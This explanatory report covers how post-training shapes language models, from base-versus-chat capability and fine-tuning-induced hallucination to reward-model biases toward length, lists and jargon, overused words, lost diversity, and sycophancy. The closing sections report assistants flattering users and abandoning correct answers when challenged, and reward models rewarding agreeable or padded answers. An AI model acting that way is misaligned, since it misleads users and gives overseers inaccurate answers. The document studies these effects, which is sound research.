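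These percentages understate the effect of post-training. The base model was given the opening of the chat model's answer, and after "Thank you for asking! The" the likely continuation is an answer. A few tokens can also change what an answer says. In a 200-token answer, 8% is 16 tokens, and if one of them is "cannot", the user may get a refusal instead of help. *Nudging* (2024) made a similar comparison with models of up to 70 billion parameters and found that base and chat models disagree more often where the base model is uncertain. Post-training thus seems to settle choices that pretraining left open, and some of those choices will affect the substance of the answer.

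Lin and colleagues also tested whether base models could do without the chat model's opening. They left the base models unchanged and put about 1,000 tokens of text before each question: a general instruction and three sample answers in an assistant's style. OpenAI models then scored the answers from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth, engagement and safety. These are the averages:

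| Base model | With the prompt | Developer's chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.74 | 4.67 |

For the two stronger base models, giving the model a page of text worked as well as post-training or slightly better. The gaps are small and the judges were models, so the closeness of the scores matters more than their order. The researchers say that coding and mathematics may still need training.

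### The GPT-4 exam scores

OpenAI compared GPT-4 before and after RLHF on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%, and OpenAI concluded that post-training does not substantially alter the base model's capability. Individual exams moved more than the average did:

| Exam | Base model | After RLHF |
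|---|---|---|
| US chemistry olympiad, local section | 51.7% | 63.3% |
| GRE, quantitative | 57.5% | 67.5% |
| LSAT | 67.0% | 72.0% |
| GRE, verbal | 87.5% | 90.0% |
| SAT, reading | 92.3% | 90.4% |
| SAT, mathematics | 91.4% | 86.2% |
| AP Art History | 72.5% | 66.2% |
| SAT, writing | 90.9% | 84.1% |

Some of the variation between subjects is probably noise, since the exams are short. The chemistry scores are consistent with 31 and 38 correct answers out of 60, a difference of seven questions. Still, real gains in some subjects and real losses in others could leave the average stable. Multiple-choice questions also include the right answer, so a model only has to pick it out. People normally use a chat model to get written answers, but OpenAI acknowledges that it could not fairly compare the two models on questions that ask for them.

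### Harder tasks and a sharper definition

*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) used tasks with checkable answers. The researchers trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 worked solutions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The mathematics-trained copy solved 46.5% of the test problems, compared with 14.7% for the LIMA-trained copy. The researchers then had GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, choose between the two copies' answers, using the judging instructions from the LIMA study. It chose the LIMA-trained copy's answers 84.4% of the time and the mathematics-trained copy's 0.24% of the time.

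The judge, GPT-4o, overwhelmingly favoured a model that got six in seven maths problems wrong. Human judges might have done better, and GPT-4o did favour the more accurate copy on questions that require chaining several facts together. But the mathematics result badly weakens LIMA's evidence, because it shows that a win rate can be high when accuracy is low. Raghavendra and colleagues also found that about 100 examples were enough to fix most formatting errors, while reasoning errors kept falling as they added thousands more.

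Whether this refutes the hypothesis depends on what "capability" means. A base model that solves a problem once in ten attempts has the capability in one sense and lacks it in another. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace the word with a quantity:

C(T at level δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T, given the model's weights θ

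The program can contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights, and its length measures how much added information the model needs to reach that score. The hypothesis is then that a short program is enough for many difficult tasks. Nobody can compute the true minimum length, so the researchers report the shortest programs they found.

For Olmo 3 32B, an open base model, 4,358 bits of information (545 bytes, roughly a short paragraph) were enough to reach 72.2% on GSM8K. None of the three base models studied scored above 30% without help. Getting the last few points took far more information. The smaller Olmo 3 7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its best score before post-training, while after post-training, information beyond 10,000 bits made almost no difference. Post-training therefore let models perform well with much less information. It also raised the best GSM8K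 score for SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, from 58.4% to 82.8%. The researchers caution that the developers of both models had included GSM8K's training problems in post-training, which could partly explain the results.

The amount of information in the ratings also limits what they can teach. InstructGPT's raters ranked at most nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Nine answers can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so a ranking of nine holds at most 18.5 bits if there are no ties. Even if every ranking had been that long, together they would hold about 76 kilobytes. That leaves little room for facts about the world, though Vergara-Browne and colleagues' results suggest it is more than enough to change how a model uses the facts it has.

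### Why "just style" understates the effect

Lambert, in *Beyond "Just Style"*, agrees that preference training adds little information. He shows how Tülu 3 70B, an open model he helped develop, answered a question about what RLHF is before and after preference training. The two answers have similar content, but the later one is longer and more structured. Lambert objects to treating such changes as unimportant. He argues that style is closely tied to the information itself, and that good preference training also raises scores on widely used evaluations.

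A language model produces each token from the ones before it, so the way an answer begins affects what the model works out later. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) isolated the simplest part of what post-training had changed and added it to a base model. The base model had tended to answer at once and was sometimes wrong. With this stylistic change, it opened with phrases such as "To find", worked through numbered steps and gave correct answers more consistently.

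Preference training can also make a model choose better among the answers it already gives. Interconnects' *How RLHF works, part 2*, an earlier version of Lambert's argument, quotes Meta's explanation of why training on preference rankings greatly improved Llama 3's reasoning and coding. According to Meta, the model sometimes produced the right reasoning on questions it struggled with, and the rankings taught it to select that reasoning. Lambert dislikes this description because it credits a computation with too much agency, but the formula for ideal training predicts the same effect without assuming any. Suppose a model answers correctly 20% of the time, and correct answers earn one point more reward than wrong ones. At β = 0.5, training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 7.4, and the model is then right 65% of the time, so it will seem far more capable to someone who asks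 only once.

Preference training can also make a model worse at some tasks. Lambert quotes the developers of Alibaba's early Qwen models, who reported that DPO improved human preference scores but lowered benchmark scores. RLHF had similarly weakened InstructGPT's reading ability.

Researchers still disagree about whether training with verifiable rewards extends what a base model can solve. An automatic check can approve a correct answer that no rater would have recognised, so this training could in principle take a model further than ratings can. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, describes tests in which the base model and the trained model each get k attempts at a problem, which counts as solved if any attempt succeeds. Some trained models do better when k is 1 but no better, or even worse, when k is large, which suggests that training mostly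 made them more reliable at finding solutions the base model already found occasionally. The review also cites a proof that a family of these methods makes no progress if the base model cannot generate any correct answer. In practice, though, a model described as unable to solve a problem often has a tiny chance of solving it. If a solution takes ten steps and a base model gets each one right 10% of the time, it succeeds once in ten billion attempts. If training on shorter problems raises each step to 90%, it succeeds 35% of the time, which seems like more than selecting among answers the base model already produced. According to the review, the outcome depends on the base model and the training regimen, and leaked test problems make the results hard to interpret.

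### Looking for facts inside the model

The experiments so far tested what models know through their answers. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the internal activity of base and chat models. They gave a model a false statement, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", and asked whether it was true. They then replaced the activity at one layer and one token with the activity from a run on "The city of Paris is in France", and measured how far the model's answer moved towards "true". Repeating this for every layer and token showed where the model uses the fact.

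The maps for Llama 3.1 8B and its chat version correlated above 0.98 on all seven sets of statements. The researchers set the weaker half of the range to zero before comparing the maps, so the method could have missed subtle differences. Activity copied from the base model almost always worked in the chat model, but copying in the other direction often failed. The researchers conclude that the chat model still uses the base model's representations of facts but has also developed new ones.

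They also looked for a "truthfulness direction" by subtracting a model's average activity on false statements from its average on true ones. When they used the base model's direction to sort the chat model's activity into true and false, the accuracy was within four percentage points of that achieved with the chat model's own direction. The base model's refusal direction had much less effect on the chat model, which normally refused 98% of harmful requests. Removing the chat model's own refusal direction cut that to 1%, but removing the base model's cut it only to 95%. This makes the truthfulness result more convincing, because a similar method did detect a change where post-training had made one.

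Du and colleagues used fairly small models and very simple statements. A model can also give a false answer even if its internal activity separates true statements from false ones, for example because training has rewarded agreeable answers.

### Demonstrations that teach a model to invent

If a model lacks a fact, developers might try to add it by having a domain expert write a demonstration. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of fine-tuning a model on facts it lacks. They asked PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, each of a large set of factual questions 170 times, varying the examples in the prompt. They classed a fact as unknown to the model if the right answer never came up, which was the case for 36% of the questions. They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized sets with different shares of unknown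 facts and tested it on other questions.

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When the researchers stopped training at the point where it did best on held-out questions, it had learned few of them and they had done almost no harm. With longer training it learned them all, and its other answers got worse. A simple equation fits the test accuracy, in per cent, well:

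accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned ÷ all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned ÷ all examples)

The damage extended to questions that the base model had always got right when giving its most probable answer. A version trained only on unknown facts answered 95.6% of these correctly at the early stopping point and 55.8% after full training. A version trained only on well-known facts stayed above 98%.

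A likely explanation is that a demonstration rewards the model for reproducing the expert's exact answer, whether or not the model has information to support it. If the answer is a date that never appeared in pretraining, the model may memorise it, but it is also trained to state dates without support. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) found that a model's wrong answers to unfamiliar questions tend to resemble the answers attached to unfamiliar training examples. Developers can use this by making "I don't know" the demonstrated answer for unfamiliar examples. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes an earlier finding that names a model has newly learned as answers also become more probable in unrelated contexts.

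Preference comparisons carry less of this risk. The model in training has usually written both answers, so the rater's choice shifts probability between answers it could already produce and adds no outside facts. Gekhman and colleagues studied only demonstrations and left open whether DPO has the same problem. It might when the model didn't write the answers itself. Interconnects describes popular open datasets in which GPT-4 picks winners among other models' answers, and training on a stronger model's winning answer is much like training on a demonstration.

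Comparisons can still encourage a model to make things up in another way. If raters can't check a date but prefer an answer that gives one to an answer that admits ignorance, the model will learn to supply dates. The reward model has gaps in its knowledge too. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples* reports that the reward model's errors on unfamiliar facts can significantly undermine reinforcement learning meant to make answers more factual.

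### Telling missing knowledge from missing access

Gekhman and colleagues' sorting method suggests a practical test. If the base model, given a few examples, answers a question correctly in any of many attempts, then it already had the knowledge and the chat model is just better at bringing it out. Most of the differences a user would notice are of this kind. The chat model answers a question instead of adding quiz options to it, gets the answer right on the first try more often, and writes out its steps.

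Post-training can also stop a model from using knowledge it already has. When asked whether Facebook had changed its corporate name, the chat version of Mistral 7B said it had not. The base model correctly gave the new name when Lin and colleagues prompted it with their sample answers. So when a chat model denies a fact or refuses a question, its base model may still have the answer.

Clear differences in knowledge are rarer. The simplest case is an event after the pretraining data ends, which a chat model can know about only from later training or from text supplied with the question, such as search results. Even here, access to what the model already knows accounts for part of the difference. Raghavendra and colleagues wrote questions about 100 news events from after Llama 3 8B's cutoff. The base model answered 8% of the direct questions correctly, while a version trained on question answering,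 with no newer facts in its training data, answered 32%, presumably because it made better use of related knowledge or guessed better.

Rephrasing a question, showing an example of the answer wanted or asking for the steps can help a user get a fact that the model has but fails to give. If the fact is missing, the user has to supply a source. It is hard to tell which problem one has. When Gekhman and colleagues asked PaLM 2-S where a place called Benedict was, its answers included Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, but never the correct answer, Hubbard County. Such scattered guesses suggest that the fact is missing. But preference training can make a model give an answer it only slightly favored nearly every time, so a chat model might name the same wrong state every time.

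## How does rating change the style of answers?

Ratings add few facts to a model, but they noticeably change how it writes. Its answers get longer and contain more headings and lists, it uses some words far more often than people do, and its answers to the same prompt vary less. Demonstrations can cause such changes too, because a model that learns to imitate written answers also picks up their style. To find out what ratings add, researchers take a model already trained on demonstrations, train it further on raters' preferences and look at what changes. Comparing a base model with a finished chat model can't separate the effects of ratings from those of demonstrations.

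### Length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of RLHF's apparent improvement comes from longer answers. They started from 7-billion-parameter Llama models already trained on demonstrations, so the changes they saw came from preference training. Human raters labelled only one of the three datasets, WebGPT, which contains long answers to open questions. Stack pairs answers from the question site Stack Exchange and treats the one with more upvotes as preferred. For RLCD, a model wrote both answers, and the one it was told to make unhelpful was labelled as rejected.

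Rewards might rise after RLHF because answers get longer and the reward model scores longer answers higher, or because answers improve in other ways. To separate these effects, the researchers grouped answers into 20-token length bands and compared rewards before and after RLHF within each band.

| Dataset | Average length before RLHF | Average length after | Share of reward gain not due to length | How often the preferred answer was the longer one |
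|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 tokens | 230 tokens | 2% | 55.7% |
| Stack | 203 tokens | 257 tokens | 53% | 59.6% |
| RLCD | 59 tokens | 94 tokens | 27% | 63.1% |

On WebGPT, answers more than doubled in length, and only 2% of the gain in reward came from higher reward at a given length. That figure rests on a small part of the data, because the old and new answers overlapped little in length. With a stronger KL penalty, which held the average answer to 120 tokens, the share was still only 15%.

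WebGPT's raters only mildly preferred longer answers, but the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length among answers to the same prompt. The model matched the raters' choices 61.5% of the time, and always picking the longer answer would have achieved about half of that improvement over chance. Singhal and colleagues followed the model's training and found that its predictions stayed uncertain for most pairs. Its confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly followed length. Length is easy to detect and predicts the raters' choices slightly more often than not, so a reward model that can't learn what else the raters liked will rely on it.

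The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that measures nothing but length:

reward = 1 − |length / target length − 1|

A panel of OpenAI models, simulating human raters, compared the resulting models with the demonstration-only models. On WebGPT, the panel preferred the model trained on the formula to the demonstration-only model 56% of the time, against 58% for ordinary RLHF. The figures were 59% and 58% on Stack, and 64% and 63% on RLCD. On this measure, ordinary RLHF did almost no better than rewarding length alone.

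Length can't fully explain the panel's preferences, though the panel may have liked long answers. When the researchers took the longest of eight answers from the demonstration-only WebGPT model, those answers averaged 141 tokens, and the panel preferred them only 48% of the time. The model trained on the formula did better with 118 tokens. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty discouraged padding and repetition, so the model reached the target by writing more descriptive answers. Without the penalty, its win rate fell to 53%.

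Attempts to remove the bias had mixed results. One attempt balanced the comparisons so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. This worked very well on Stack, where answers shrank to 148 tokens and the panel preferred them to those from ordinary RLHF 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the balanced reward model was right only 52.6% of the time, so it had learned almost nothing from the raters apart from length. On RLCD, the reward model's scores still correlated with length nearly as closely as before. Subtracting a penalty for length from the reward often stopped training from making progress.

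Later developers have corrected for length in both evaluation and training. Lambert notes that AlpacaEval and WildBench, two automatic tests of chat models, now adjust their scores for length so that shorter answers aren't at a disadvantage. Tülu 3's developers used a version of DPO meant to control length, but the model's answer to the question about RLHF was still nearly twice as long after preference training as before.

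### How researchers find out what a dataset rewards

Answer length is easy to measure, but researchers who test only for known biases will miss others. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to find features without listing them in advance.

The researchers first convert each answer in a pair into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and subtract one from the other. A small network called a sparse autoencoder learns to represent these differences with 32 features, of which about four apply to any one pair. The researchers then give a language model five pairs in which a feature is strong, and it describes the difference in words, for example "uses emojis". They keep a description only if it also fits other pairs. Finally, they fit a regression that predicts the raters' choices from each feature while holding the difference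 in length constant.

The first two steps, which don't use the ratings, show which preferences a dataset could reveal. Raters can't express a view on lists, for example, if both answers always contain them. PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values and contentious topics, takes its answers from 21 models, which differ in tone and in whether they engage with the question. For the Community Alignment dataset, one model wrote four answers with deliberately different values. These answers differ more in content and less in style than PRISM's, so they offer less evidence about how people want an answer to sound.

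Across seven datasets, the features achieved 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over chance. In 60.4% of cases, at least one of a pair's active features matched the rater's written explanation, compared with 33.3% for features picked at random from the inactive ones.

The regression finds correlations, though, and these can mislead. In Community Alignment, an emphasis on environmental sustainability was associated with a win rate 34 percentage points lower. Political opposition seems an unlikely explanation, since most of the raters were centrist or left-leaning. The examples suggest that these answers lost because the prompts had nothing to do with sustainability. A reward model trained on this data might still learn to penalise answers that emphasise sustainability, even when it is relevant.

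To test whether a feature causes people to prefer an answer, researchers have to change that feature alone. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite answers to add length, lists, jargon, vagueness or flattery, then rewrite the results without the added feature, so that both versions were GPT-4o rewrites. For each feature, people judged 100 pairs, with three judgements per pair, and the researchers compared the majority verdicts with those of reward models and commercial chat models.

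For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people on more than half the pairs. The training data may explain the disagreement over jargon. When only one of two answers contained jargon, raters had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time, perhaps because experts' answers tend to contain both technical terms and better information. When jargon was the only difference, people no longer favoured it, but the reward models did. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward model's. Some of the style that users complain about may come from features that raters never wanted for their own sake.

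### Formatting and tone

For lists, by contrast, the reward models had learned a preference that people actually have. In the training data that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, raters chose a structured answer over an unstructured one 65.5% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, the reward models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time. People favoured lists about as heavily, and their choices differed from the models' on only about 15% of pairs. However, the questions were single sentences from a public comparison site, so the result might not hold for an essay or a letter of condolence.

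Before preference training, Tülu 3 explained RLHF in four paragraphs of prose. Afterwards, its explanation had three lists with a total of thirteen items, each starting with a bold label. Both versions had learned from the same demonstrations, so preference training caused the change.

The comparison site is LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes how visitors type any prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for one, or declare a tie or both bad. The site ranks models by these votes. Movva and colleagues found that headings, lists and bold type raised an answer's predicted win rate there by 19 percentage points at equal length. For two otherwise evenly matched answers, that means winning about 59.5% of votes instead of 40.5%. The researchers excluded prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics, where formatting presumably matters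 less.

A developer could therefore climb the rankings by adding headings. To counter this, LMArena also calculates style-controlled rankings, which add terms for length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A beats B) = σ(strength of A − strength of B + c × difference in style)

Both c and the models' strengths are estimated from the votes. Suppose that model A wins 60% of its votes against model B, which is a gap of 0.405, and that heavier formatting accounts for 0.3 of it. The ranking then uses the remaining gap of 0.105, which corresponds to a win rate of 53%. This correction changes the ranking but leaves the models as they were, and it discounts formatting even where headings helped the reader. Its main benefit is that a developer can see whether a new model's lead depends on style.

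Preferences about tone vary much more between groups of raters than preferences about formatting. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) scores how strongly a dataset favours a trait, with zero meaning no preference. Politeness scored 0.14 in MultiPref and 0.15 in PRISM, but only 0.01 in votes from a public arena. Verbosity scored above zero in all three. Movva and colleagues likewise found that LMArena's voters and Reddit's users favoured an informal tone, while PRISM's raters disliked it. In Community Alignment, optimistic answers that left out criticism gained 12 points, whereas Reddit's users preferred a critical stance.

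These results show no single human preference for warmth, so how warm a model becomes will depend on which datasets its developers use and what they tell the raters. Combining datasets may train the model in contradictory ways. Warmth can also turn into flattery, which has its own causes.

### Overused words

After ChatGPT's release, readers noticed that "delve", "intricate" and "realm" had become much more common in scientific papers, and many blamed human feedback. Juzek and Ward (2025) looked for evidence of this link in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*.

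In one study, two versions of Llama 3.2 3B, the base model and the chat model, each wrote the second half of 9,853 abstracts of medical papers from 2020. The chat model used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, against 0.6 for the base model, and "underscore" 124.9 times against 4.3. Of 32 words that earlier studies had identified as overused, 28 were more frequent in the chat model's text. The base model's rate for "nuanced" reflects only about one occurrence in its whole output, so the paper's figure of a more than 8,000% increase is imprecise. "Radar" also rose by about 2,600%, because some of the abstracts were about radar.

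This comparison shows that post-training changed the vocabulary, but not which part of post-training changed it, because the chat model had learned from both demonstrations and comparisons of answers. Juzek and Ward say that nobody has linked demonstrations to overused words, but this does not show that there is no link.

They then tested raters directly. They had the chat model write hundreds of versions of 50 abstracts, and selected 30 pairs of similar length in which one version had many of the suspect words and the other had few. They recruited 400 people from countries such as Kenya, Nigeria and the Philippines, where AI companies often hire raters. After they removed people who failed attention checks or answered too fast, 4,039 ratings remained. The version with more suspect words won 52.4% of them.

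A preference this small could matter, since ideal training at β = 0.1 would turn 52.4% into about 72%. It is less certain that the preference exists. In the researchers' main test, chance would produce such a result less than 1% of the time, but the test treats every rating as independent, although each person rated up to 20 pairs. A second analysis allows for differences between people and between pairs and again gives 52.4%. The paper reports this as highly significant, but the test compares the figure with zero instead of 50%, the relevant baseline. The published numbers imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which puts the result only one and a half standard errors above chance, normally not enough to count as significant.

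Two other details weaken the link. The researchers excluded texts containing the best-known AI words, including "delve", because people have come to dislike them, so the experiment did not directly test "delve". And in pairs where one version contained "nuanced", the word with the largest increase, raters chose that version only 46.6% of the time. They may have recognised it as a chatbot's word, but the researchers noticed this pattern only afterwards.

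If raters do favour such words, the most popular explanation is regional English. "Delve" may be more common in the English of African raters than in that of the mostly American and British critics. Juzek and Ward say that follow-up work has not confirmed this, and their own experiment can't confirm it because it had no comparison group from elsewhere. InstructGPT's contractors don't fit the explanation especially well either, since the largest national groups in the survey were Filipino, Bangladeshi and American. Another possible reason is age, since raters tend to be young and almost all the overused words were already becoming more common before chatbots. Models may therefore have sped up an ordinary change in the language.

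The third possibility is the rating task itself. People who skim two unfamiliar abstracts may treat learned-sounding words as a sign of quality, wherever they grew up. This seems the most plausible of the three explanations because it fits the results on length and jargon and doesn't depend on a particular workforce. Showing the same pairs to raters in several countries, once in a hurry and once with plenty of time, would help decide between them. Researchers could separate the effect of comparisons from that of demonstrations by counting learned-sounding words at each stage of an open model's training.

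### Sameness

A user who asks a chat model for ten stories may get ten versions of the same story. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared models after training on demonstrations with models after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF helped the models handle prompts unlike those in training, but made their outputs less diverse. The researchers describe this as a trade-off, so a developer who wants varied stories might reasonably stop training at a different point from one who wants reliable answers to unusual requests.

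More recent measurements suggest that comparisons are not always the cause of reduced variety in answers. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) tracks a family of models through each stage of training. One of its measures counts the different word sequences in several answers to the same prompt and adjusts for length. Higher scores mean more variety.

| Task | Base model | After demonstrations | After comparisons (DPO) | Final model |
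|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (XSum) | 1.09 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Summaries (CNN/DM) | 1.04 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Stories (WritingPrompts) | 1.16 | 1.02 | 1.05 | 1.02 |
| Conversations about values (PRISM) | 1.09 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| General instructions (Alpaca) | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

On XSum, comparisons caused most of the loss of variety. On CNN/DM, the other set of summaries, demonstrations caused all of the loss and comparisons reversed some of it. For stories, the final score is the same as the score after demonstrations, so demonstrations with more varied wording could increase a story-writing model's variety more than any change to the ratings. A second family of models, which learned to reason before answering, kept almost all its variety on stories, with a final score of 1.12. However, the measure covers only wording, so stories that score as varied can still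 share a plot.

*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* also finds that the two kinds of training affect diversity differently. Their effects on the diversity of the model's next-token predictions differ from their effects on the diversity of whole answers.

Where comparisons do reduce variety, one possible cause is that raters like text that feels familiar, as Zhang and colleagues argued in 2025. The formula for ideal training shows how little of this it would take. Suppose that a model has three equally good openings for a story and uses them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. Suppose also that raters slightly favour the more typical text, so that an opening twice as probable as another wins 51.7% of comparisons. This corresponds to a reward of 0.1 times the logarithm of the opening's old probability, and the formula then becomes:

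new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + 0.1/β)

At β = 0.1, the share of answers with the most common opening rises from 50% to 66%. At β = 0.02, the value used for InstructGPT, it rises to 95%. Raters who see only a few answers at once could not notice this, because each opening is good on its own and the repetition only shows across many conversations.

Different companies' models can also resemble one another, a pattern Jiang and colleagues (2025) call an "Artificial Hivemind". Ratings may contribute, since many open reward models learn from the same preference datasets, and developers who use AI feedback often rely on the same few models as judges. But the models also share much of their pretraining text, so some similarity would remain without ratings.

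Developers can reward variety directly. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds a bonus for novelty to the usual reward. On four small models, this raised diversity scores by 6% to 18% over standard RLHF while keeping a good balance between variety and quality. The gains are modest, and a bonus for unusual wording may not produce new ideas.

### Do people want this style?

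Readers often wouldn't be better off without these effects, so "bias" can be the wrong word for them. Movva and colleagues found that raters consistently preferred direct, relevant answers and structured formatting across their datasets. In Community Alignment, writing paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered an answer's win rate by 48 points. Lambert argues that average users often like longer, complete answers, citing Starling Beta, a 2024 model that rose ten places on LMArena after preference training. Its answers had become longer, but in a way that helped the people judging them.

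Users also value conciseness, so the length of answers that training produces does not simply reflect the length people want. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) finds that voters on the same site favour clarity, thoroughness, accuracy and conciseness, and that humour hardly matters. More than a quarter of those prompts concern engineering and technology, which may explain why jokes did better in Movva and colleagues' more subjective sample. Lambert attributes the high ranking of Meta's Llama 3 chat models partly to answers that were more succinct and clever than their rivals'.

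The reply that users like structure is therefore right about lists, partly right about length and mostly wrong about jargon. It also relies on quick judgments, and Lambert notes that long answers can feel more thorough or trustworthy to people who judge them quickly. A rater who compares two answers once doesn't have to keep reading others like them, and nobody in these studies measured whether preferences change after repeated exposure.

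### What corrections achieve

Developers can change what raters reward, as OpenAI does in Project Lily's guides by telling them to mark down emojis and formulaic phrases. They can also correct the reward model. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the rejected answer had artificially increased jargon, vagueness or another feature. The reward models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. For lists it rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, because the models had scored lists about right before and now scored them too low. Scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed. The researchers did not train a chat model with the corrected reward models, so the effect on actual answers is unknown.

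Developers can also choose between finished versions of a model on other grounds. According to Lambert, the Olmo 3 team preferred a version with higher scores in mathematics, coding and reasoning over versions that did best on chat tests judged by models. This limits how much quality developers give up for style, but it doesn't change the style of the version they choose.

All these corrections still aim at one style for everyone. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of Community Alignment's raters preferred paragraphs to lists, so no single setting can satisfy all of them. The researchers therefore adjusted only that preference for each rater, using up to 16 of the person's earlier conversations. This improved predictions of the rater's other choices by as much as 1.1%, a small but statistically reliable gain, without adjusting for the person's political or moral preferences.

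## Does feedback make a model agree with its user?

GPT-4 once correctly told a user that China was the largest producer of rice in 2020. The user replied that this didn't seem right and asked whether it was sure. GPT-4 apologised and changed its answer to India, though the user had given no evidence and hadn't named another country. This is sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. The model had just given the right answer, so ignorance can't explain the error. Praising weak work or approving a bad plan is also sycophancy, though it is harder to say what the right answer would have been in those cases.

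### What raters and reward models prefer

The rice example comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, in which Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. All five were sycophantic. They praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it, and less if the user claimed to dislike it. When the user suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, even if the user added "but I'm really not sure". When a user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often accepted the error, although they could name the real poet if asked. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when the user challenged its answer.

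These models are obsolete, but the researchers also looked in the ratings for a cause of the models' agreement with users. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from one of Anthropic's preference datasets and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs. A regression on these features correctly predicted raters' choices 71.3% of the time, about as well as a large reward model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user was consistently one of the strongest predictors, but raters also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

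Training can turn even a six-point preference for agreeable answers into a strong tendency to agree with users. But when the user is wrong, raters' preference for true answers favors disagreeing, so the result depends on which preference is stronger. Raters who can't tell which answer is true have little reason to reject the agreeable one.

Sharma and colleagues tested this conflict with 266 misconceptions. In each test, a user stated a misconception, one answer persuasively agreed, and another corrected it. The reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. This comparison favored the sycophantic answers, because the bare corrections gave no reasons and each sycophantic answer was the best of 4,096 attempts, as scored by another reward model. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the reward model usually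 scored it higher. On the hardest misconceptions, though, it still scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers without internet access also tended to choose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

This reward model sometimes gives higher scores to answers that agree with the user, but using it didn't always increase agreement. Biased feedback and repetition of users' mistakes both increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. However, when the researchers sampled several answers and kept the one with the highest score, repetition of mistakes became less common.

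### When training increases agreement

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive the condition under which feedback makes a model agree with its user. They start from the formula for ideal training, where their β is 1/β in this report's notation.

Take a prompt that contains a false belief, and divide the possible answers into those that agree with it and those that correct it. Let p be the probability that the model agreed before training. Let M_agree be the average of the training multiplier, exp(r/β), over the agreeing answers, weighted by how often the model gave them, and M_correct the same average over the corrections. Then:

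new odds of agreeing = p / (1 − p) × M_agree / M_correct

Agreement increases exactly when M_agree is larger than M_correct. If the KL penalty is strong, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the condition is simply that agreeing answers have the higher average reward. With a weaker penalty, the few answers with the highest scores count for much more. Suppose that every correction scores 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth, which is unusually charming, scores 3. The agreeing answers average only 0.3. If the model agreed half the time before training, this is the result:

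| Strength of the KL penalty, β | Share of answers that agree after training |
|---|---|
| 2 | 45% |
| 1 | 52% |
| 0.5 | 85% |

So a reward model can favour corrections on average and still train the chat model to agree.

The rewards come from raters' comparisons of answers, including pairs in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters' choices, the difference in reward between the two answers equals the log odds that raters prefer the agreeing one. Agreeing answers therefore have the higher average reward exactly when these log odds average above zero across the pairs. This may not happen even if raters prefer agreement in most pairs, because a few strong preferences for corrections can outweigh many slight preferences for agreement.

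Shapira and colleagues tested how common the problem is, using factual questions on which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers agreeing with the user and 64 correcting the user, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers increased sycophancy on those prompts, especially when there were more answers to choose from, but reduced it on the others. The share of prompts that favor agreement could differ for answers the model writes without being told whether to agree.

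The proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief:

λ = β · log(M_agree / M_correct), or zero if this is negative

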